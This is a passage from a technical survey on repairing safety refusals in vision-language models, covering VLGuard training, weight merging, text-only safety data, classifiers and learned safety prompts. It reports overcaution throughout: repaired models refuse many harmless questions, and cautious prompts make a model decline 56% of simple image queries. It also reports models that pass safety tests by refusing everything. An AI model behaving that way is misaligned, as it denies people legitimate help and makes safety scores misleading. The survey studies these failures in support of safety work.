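| VLGuard after image training | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| Merged | 0.3% | 0.7% | not given | 61.6% |

### During image training

The repair that takes the least extra compute is adding VLGuard to the existing training conversations, since its 2,000 examples make LLaVA-1.5's training set only about 0.3% larger. In Lee and colleagues' test, this had almost no effect on image ability or over-refusal, but it did little to restore refusals of harmful typed requests. Image training had raised the rate of harmful answers to text requests by 44 percentage points, and adding VLGuard lowered it by fewer than ten.

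The 3.1% for images also makes the graft look safer than it was. The rates on the image benchmarks were 0.4% on MM-SafetyBench, 0.0% on FigStep and 39.5% on SIUO, for an unweighted average of 13.3%. The published figure is consistent with an average weighted by the number of test items, in which SIUO counts for only about 7%. The graft had apparently learned to refuse requests that look like VLGuard's, but it still gave harmful answers to about 40% of the requests in SIUO, which pair a picture and text that are each harmless alone.

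Training on refusals unrelated to harm is much less effective at reducing harmful answers at this stage. Wang and colleagues took ordinary conversations about medical images, replaced an answer in each with a fixed refusal, and added them to LLaVA-1.5's training data. With about 13,000 of these examples, 2% of the data, the harmful-answer rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 96% to 59%, while the rate on FigStep stayed above 99%. Raising the share to 5% didn't help. Lee and colleagues used far fewer examples, but theirs showed refusals of harmful requests. With the same Vicuna backbone as Wang and colleagues used, VLGuard lowered the combined image rate from 97.3% to 8.0%. The two groups used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

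Two other changes to image training, freezing the middle layers and ReGap's penalty on the modality gap, reduced harmful answers to images much less than VLGuard did.

### After image training

A second round of training on VLGuard took Lee and colleagues about an hour on four H100 processors, or about $12 at $3 per GPU-hour. It reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 1% on both text and images.

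The model then refused 73.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 19.6% for the unrepaired graft. The original Llama 2 Chat had already refused 68.0%, so most of this over-refusal is a return to the backbone's earlier behavior. The increase over the original model was much larger for Vicuna, which refused 27.3% of the harmless questions before any image training and 92.8% after image training and VLGuard.

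Image accuracy fell from 64.3% to 42.3%, mostly because of one benchmark, MME, where the score fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. MMBench fell only from 65.3% to 60.1%, and SEED-Bench from 67.1% to 64.3%. Guessing would score about 50% on MME's yes-or-no questions, so a score of 2% means the scoring program found almost no usable answers, either because the model refused or replied in the wrong form. The other two benchmarks show that the model forgot only a little of its image training in the second round, although Lee and colleagues suggest forgetting as the explanation for the drop.

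Much of this damage is probably avoidable. Wang and colleagues trained the released LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard with LoRA, once alone and once with 5,000 ordinary examples from the model's own training data. They also tried 2,000 of the medical conversations with fixed refusals, again with 5,000 ordinary examples. They counted replies without a refusal phrase as harmful. The last column shows the refusal rate for XSTest's harmful questions minus the rate for its harmless ones.

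| Safety training | Harmful, MM-SafetyBench | Harmful questions refused | Harmless questions refused | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.4% | 75.5% | 8.0% | 67.5 |
| VLGuard alone | 0.1% | 99.0% | 48.0% | 51.0 |
| VLGuard and ordinary examples | 0.2% | 96.5% | 22.8% | 73.7 |
| Refusals on medical images and ordinary examples | 5.6% | 82.0% | 9.6% | 72.4 |

The ordinary examples halved over-refusal with almost no loss of safety. Without them, the model also lost about five points on ScienceQA and became worse at distinguishing harmful questions from harmless ones, although its score on MM-SafetyBench was nearly perfect.

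The ordinary examples should come from the graft's own training set, which someone repairing their own graft will already have. LLaVA-NeXT's training data aren't public, so Wang and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5's examples for it too, and the Mistral version's score on VizWiz fell from 65.0% to 53.2%.

The last row of the table is surprising because nothing in the safety data was harmful, yet the trained model refused mostly harmful requests. Refusals made up 28.6% of this training set. If the model had only learned to refuse that share of all requests, it would still have answered about 70% of the harmful ones. This suggests that it could still distinguish harmful requests and had only stopped refusing them when an image was present. However, the repaired model also refused 11.6% of a sample of ordinary image instructions from another dataset, up from none, possibly because many of the medical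 conversations included requests to describe images.

SPA-VL is a safety dataset that pairs a better and a worse reply to the same request, with images. Lee and colleagues used it for direct preference optimisation on a model made by adding image input to Tulu 2, a relative of Llama 2 that had received only supervised training. Harmful answers fell from 64.7% to 19.5% on text and from 95.4% to 14.0% on images. (The 19.5% figure doesn't fit the weighting of the other rows, which would give about 23%.) Refusals of harmless questions rose from 14.4% to 42.0%, and the score on MME, a test of image ability, fell from 63.2% to 50.2%. Training took 18 hours on four H100s and cost about $216. Compared with training on VLGuard after image training, this preserved more of the model's image ability but left many more harmful answers and cost 18 times as much.

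**Answers from the model itself.** Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) took more care with the harmless examples in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*. They studied models that can answer by marking a point or a box on an image, and another program may then act on that answer. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of one set of harmful requests when it had to answer in words, but only 9.7% when it had to draw a box.

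Their training data combine refusals, ordinary location tasks, and harmless requests close to the harmful ones. For the harmless requests, they used the unmodified model's replies, keeping only those that were correct and not refusals. They trained only the language model. Refusals rose to 92.9% in words and 96.5% for boxes, while over-refusal on matched harmless requests stayed below 4%. Over-refusal rose from 15.3% to 24.7% on MOSSBench, a separate benchmark that includes harmless requests with images. When they left out the refusals in box form, the model refused only 1.8% of the requests for boxes, so a graft that produces coordinates needs safety examples in that format.

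### Merging a cautious version with a helpful one

Lee and colleagues found that they could undo much of the damage from the second round of training by averaging weights. One of the two models was the graft after VLGuard training. The other was the same graft after further training on ordinary image conversations. Each weight of the merged model is

θ_merged = α · θ_safe + (1 − α) · θ_helpful

and α = 0.4 worked best. For Llama 2 Chat, the merged model gave as few harmful answers as the cautious version and recovered nearly all of the lost image accuracy. The Vicuna results are less favourable, but they include over-refusal:

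| Version with Vicuna | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, images | Refusals of harmless questions | Accuracy on image tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graft without repair | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% | 61.1% |
| VLGuard mixed in | 51.1% | 8.0% | 27.8% | 60.9% |
| VLGuard afterwards | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 39.9% |
| SPA-VL preferences | 33.9% | 21.3% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| Merged | 0.8% | 1.1% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

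Merging needs no training of its own. It removed nearly all of the extra over-refusal and kept harmful answers around 1%, but image accuracy was still almost 12 points below the unrepaired graft's.

Lee and colleagues appear to have chosen α on the same benchmarks they report, which makes their results somewhat optimistic. Someone repeating this should choose α on one set of requests and test on another. The more elaborate merging methods TIES and DARE scored within a point of plain averaging, so there is little reason to start with them.

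Merging requires two models with the same architecture and closely related weights. This is easy to arrange when adding an adapter to a released model, because both versions can start from the same checkpoint.

### Is safety training on text alone enough?

Text examples are easier to collect and faster to train on than examples with images, and they also seem to work. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only harmful requests and refusals. Safe replies rose from 50.6% to 96.4% on SafeBench, the question set behind FigStep, and from 25.3% to 99.6% on VLSafe. Training on image examples instead gave 99.2% on SafeBench and 96.0% on VLSafe. The text-trained model's score on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, barely changed.

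Hu and colleagues think the tests are responsible, because a model can refuse without looking at the picture if the question already states the harm. To check this, they had a safety classifier judge each question with and without its picture. On VLSafe, the classifier judged 91.4% of the pairs harmful, and it judged 91.1% harmful both with and without the picture. The two figures differed by less than one percentage point on all four datasets they checked.

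VLSBench tests models on cases where the danger appears only when the model combines the picture with the question. It has 2,241 pictures with harmless-looking questions, such as a picture of drugs and syringes with a question about getting fast results with "this equipment". GPT-4o rewrote harmful questions until they no longer revealed the content of the picture. On this test, text-only training did worse than training with images, though neither was good enough.

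Lee and colleagues' results support including images in safety training, even when models are tested on an older benchmark. When they trained the Tulu graft on text-only safety preferences, the rate of harmful answers fell from 64.7% to 40.9% on text, but only from 95.4% to 90.8% on images. On FigStep, which puts the harmful request inside the picture, the rate was still 87.6%. Hu and colleagues' SafeBench example repeats the request in the text, which may partly explain why their results disagree with Lee and colleagues'. The training data also differed.

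Text-only training is a reasonable way to restore refusals for typed requests and for requests that merely come with a picture, but it is not enough for a model with an added adapter that people will use to read documents or ask about what a camera shows.

### Repairs while the model is in use

A developer who wants to keep the backbone frozen can't use a repair that retrains it. Training refusals into the connector would leave responses to typed prompts unchanged, but a stronger instruction in the prompt could override those refusals, according to the GLM-5.2 study. The alternative is to add a safeguard around the model, such as CMRM, which corrects the model's internal vectors but gave uneven results.

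ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), a 2024 method, relies on the language model's own refusals. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the adapted model first answers normally. If a check labels the answer inappropriate, the system converts the picture into a text description that takes the user's question into account. The language model can then evaluate the request as text, the kind of input its safety training covered.

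ECSO replaces the image with a written description when a request is flagged. This can work because models may refuse more reliably when they read text. On VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused far more requests with a written caption than with the photograph. ECSO needs no training, and a harmless request that passes the check keeps its original answer. Flagged requests take at least two more steps, and the description can leave out the detail that matters. ECSO also depends on a backbone that refuses well.

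Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, had a separate text model, Llama 3.1, check each request before the image model could answer it. If Llama rejected the request, the user got a refusal. The check was much more reliable on typed words than on captions. On VLSafe, where the question states the harm, Llama 3.1 8B let through 0.7% of requests. On MM-SafetyBench's pictures of words, it let through 77.7% without a caption of the picture and 38.3% with one. When a prompt named the kind of harm to look for, those rates were 48.3% and 42.1%. The larger Llama 3.1 70B still let through 86.7% with captions but without that prompt.

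**Fixed safety prompts.** A developer can also add a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, which adds a few dozen tokens to the prompt. In *SafetyReminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues tested one called Self-Reminder. It lowered the rate of harmful answers on FigStep from 26.6% to 4.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B, but only from 74.9% to 72.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A model has to follow instructions well for this to help. AdaShield, which automatically searches for a better prompt, lowered the FigStep rate from 70.5% to 10.5% for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, according to figures that Guo and colleagues reproduce.

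Such prompts can make a model refuse many harmless requests. When Shayegani and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse dangerous requests and gave it dummy coordinates to use when refusing, it refused 43.7% of one set of harmless questions, compared with none without the prompt.

Tang and colleagues replace the written safety instruction with a learned prompt of four trained vectors and leave the model's weights unchanged. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the vectors total 16,384 numbers. They noticed that models often begin a harmful answer and add a warning only at the end, so they insert the vectors in the middle of the answer.

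1. They train a small classifier on 256 harmful and 256 harmless text prompts. It reads the model's top-layer vector and estimates whether the content is harmful.
2. They take 256 harmful and 256 harmless examples with images, cut each answer off partway and append the four vectors. After a harmful beginning, the correct continuation is a refusal. After a harmless one, it is the rest of the answer.
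3. The loss adds the usual next-token term to a small term that rewards vectors the classifier can read correctly: L = L_answer + 0.05 · L_classifier.
4. In use, the software appends the vectors after every 16 tokens and runs the classifier. If the score is above 0.8, the vectors stay and the model switches to a refusal. Otherwise the software removes them and the answer continues.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, harmful answers fell from 74.9% to 2.6% on FigStep and from 58.2% to 12.7% on MM-SafetyBench. The MM-Vet score stayed at 28%, and refusals of its questions rose from 2.3% to 3.7%. But MM-Vet lacks harmless questions that sound alarming, so the real rate of over-refusal may be higher. An application that displays text as the model writes it would also show the start of a harmful answer before the refusal.

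Training with the classifier term alone barely reduced the rate of harmful answers, which averaged 74.7% over four tests, compared with 78.4% for the untouched model. The vectors had made harmful requests easier to detect but had not made the model refuse them. A detector built into a graft must therefore trigger something that stops the answer.

**Input and output classifiers.** A separate classifier can stop a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. Output classifiers suit grafts because the answer is text even if the request was a picture or a recording, so an existing text classifier such as Llama Guard 3 can check it. Some input classifiers accept pictures. Hu and colleagues used a vision version of Llama Guard 3 to judge their test items, but their use of it doesn't measure how well it would protect a graft.

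Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless replies if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful and the graft answers 54 of them harmfully. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful answers stops 49. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the replies to the other 9,900 requests, it blocks 198 harmless ones, four-fifths of everything it stops. (The error rates are invented.)

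The safety tests must also use different classifiers to filter answers and to judge them. If Llama Guard 3 blocks every answer it considers harmful and then grades the rest, the measured rate of harmful answers will be close to zero no matter how many it misses.

### Passing the tests by refusing everything

In any of these results, the repaired model may have passed by refusing everything or producing nonsense. In one of Hu and colleagues' comparisons, for example, a method called textual unlearning made 99.8% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies on SafeBench safe, but the same model scored zero on MM-Vet because it just repeated itself.

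Guo and colleagues told three models to say "I'm sorry" after answering each question. When a judge that searches for refusal phrases scored the replies, the harmful-answer rate on FigStep fell almost to zero, although the instruction never asked the models to withhold anything. On MM-Vet, the same instruction made InternVL2 appear to refuse every question, while its accuracy fell only slightly. They also compared a phrase search with Llama Guard on the same replies, and the two agreed about as often as chance would predict, so a low harmful-answer rate is much more convincing when both methods give one.

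They also asked VLGuard-tuned models to describe harmless pictures, and the models often refused. XSTest doesn't measure this because its questions have no images. The worst figure is for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. According to Shayegani and colleagues, a 2026 study by Rong and others found that VLGuard training raised its refusal rate on MOSSBench's harmless requests from 21% to 95%.

The objection holds for several published repairs, but not all. VLGuard with ordinary examples made LLaVA-1.5-7B better at separating harmful from harmless questions, and the merged Vicuna graft's refusal rate on harmless questions was only four points higher than the original Vicuna's. Neither result could come from refusing everything. A developer needs to run the same check with harmless image requests before trusting a repair.

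**Refusing to answer what the picture shows.** Caution can also suppress ordinary answers to questions that have nothing to do with harm. In August 2026, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, gave three models the same pictures and questions twice. The second time, they told the models not to answer if they were uncertain or couldn't see the answer explicitly. Qwen3-VL-8B went from never declining to declining 56% of the questions in POPE, which only ask whether an object is present. LLaVA-1.6 declined 4%. (The published table gives these as 0.56 and 0.04 under a heading in per cent, but the text describes a substantial change, so they are almost certainly fractions.)

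To find out whether the models still used the picture, Gupta and Chakraborty compared the score of the first reply token with the original picture and with a corrupted one:

V_l = z_l(original) − z_l(corrupted)

Here z_l is the token's score at layer l. The picture still affected this score when the models declined to answer, so they hadn't stopped processing it. That alone doesn't show that they still had the right answer, because the first token of those replies is part of the refusal. The comparison also includes every question that a model answered the first time, correctly or not.

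This result came from an instruction about uncertainty, not from safety training, so it doesn't measure how much training on VLGuard or SPA-VL hurts performance. It does show that a cautious system prompt can make a capable model much less useful for simple questions. A developer who adds one should rerun the ordinary image benchmarks with that prompt and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

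### If a later user trains the weights again

Once the weights are public, no repair is certain to last. A user can leave out a system prompt or classifier, and further training can change any refusals built into the weights.

The comparisons above don't include another round of ordinary training after the repair, so they don't show which repairs last longest. There is reason to expect that further training would weaken all of them. Llama 2 Chat's original safety training was far more extensive than an hour of training on VLGuard, and image training still weakened it. In the audio experiments, LoRA training on harmless spoken questions usually made finished models give more harmful answers. Mixed training, preference training and merging all store their effect in the weights that further training changes, so a later user could weaken it without meaning to.

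A system prompt doesn't depend on particular weights. In the same audio experiments, a short system prompt sharply reduced harmful answers in models that further training had damaged. Output classifiers that read only the text should also keep working, as long as the user doesn't remove them. The learned safety prompt is less likely to work with other weights, because Tang and colleagues fit the vectors and the classifier to one model's internal states.

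A developer can best help well-meaning users by publishing the safety examples used in the repair, the ordinary examples that went with them, and the tests, because repeating an hour of training is inexpensive. None of this stops a user who wants to remove the refusals, so the developer can keep the filters in place only by hosting the model.

### Choosing a repair

The table is for developers who have already measured refusals of typed requests and of requests with images. They can usually combine the repairs.

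| Situation | Where to start | Cost to expect | Test to add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image training hasn't started and will change the backbone | Mix VLGuard into the conversations, then plan a short second round | Typed refusals stay weak after mixing alone | Typed harmful requests, and SIUO reported separately |
| The graft is finished and its backbone has changed | VLGuard with at least twice as many ordinary examples from the graft's own data | About 15 points more over-refusal on XSTest for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmless image requests that sound alarming |
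| The repaired graft refuses too much | Merge it with a version trained on ordinary conversations | 3 to 12 points of image accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests | New requests that played no part in choosing α |
| The backbone is frozen and must stay unchanged | Learned safety prompt, or a check on a written description of the picture | Extra computation, and missed details in the description | Over-refusal with the whole system running |
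| Only text safety data are available | Text-only safety training | Little protection when the harm depends on the picture | VLSBench or SIUO |
| The graft outputs boxes or coordinates | Refusals in that format, with the model's own correct answers to harmless requests | About 9 points more over-refusal on MOSSBench for Qwen3-VL-8B | The same requests in words and in the output format |
| The developer hosts the graft | An output classifier on top of any other repair | Another model to run, and some blocked harmless replies | A judge other than the classifier |
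| Anyone can download the weights | A repair in the weights, released with its data and tests | Later training may undo it | The same tests after a small round of harmless training |
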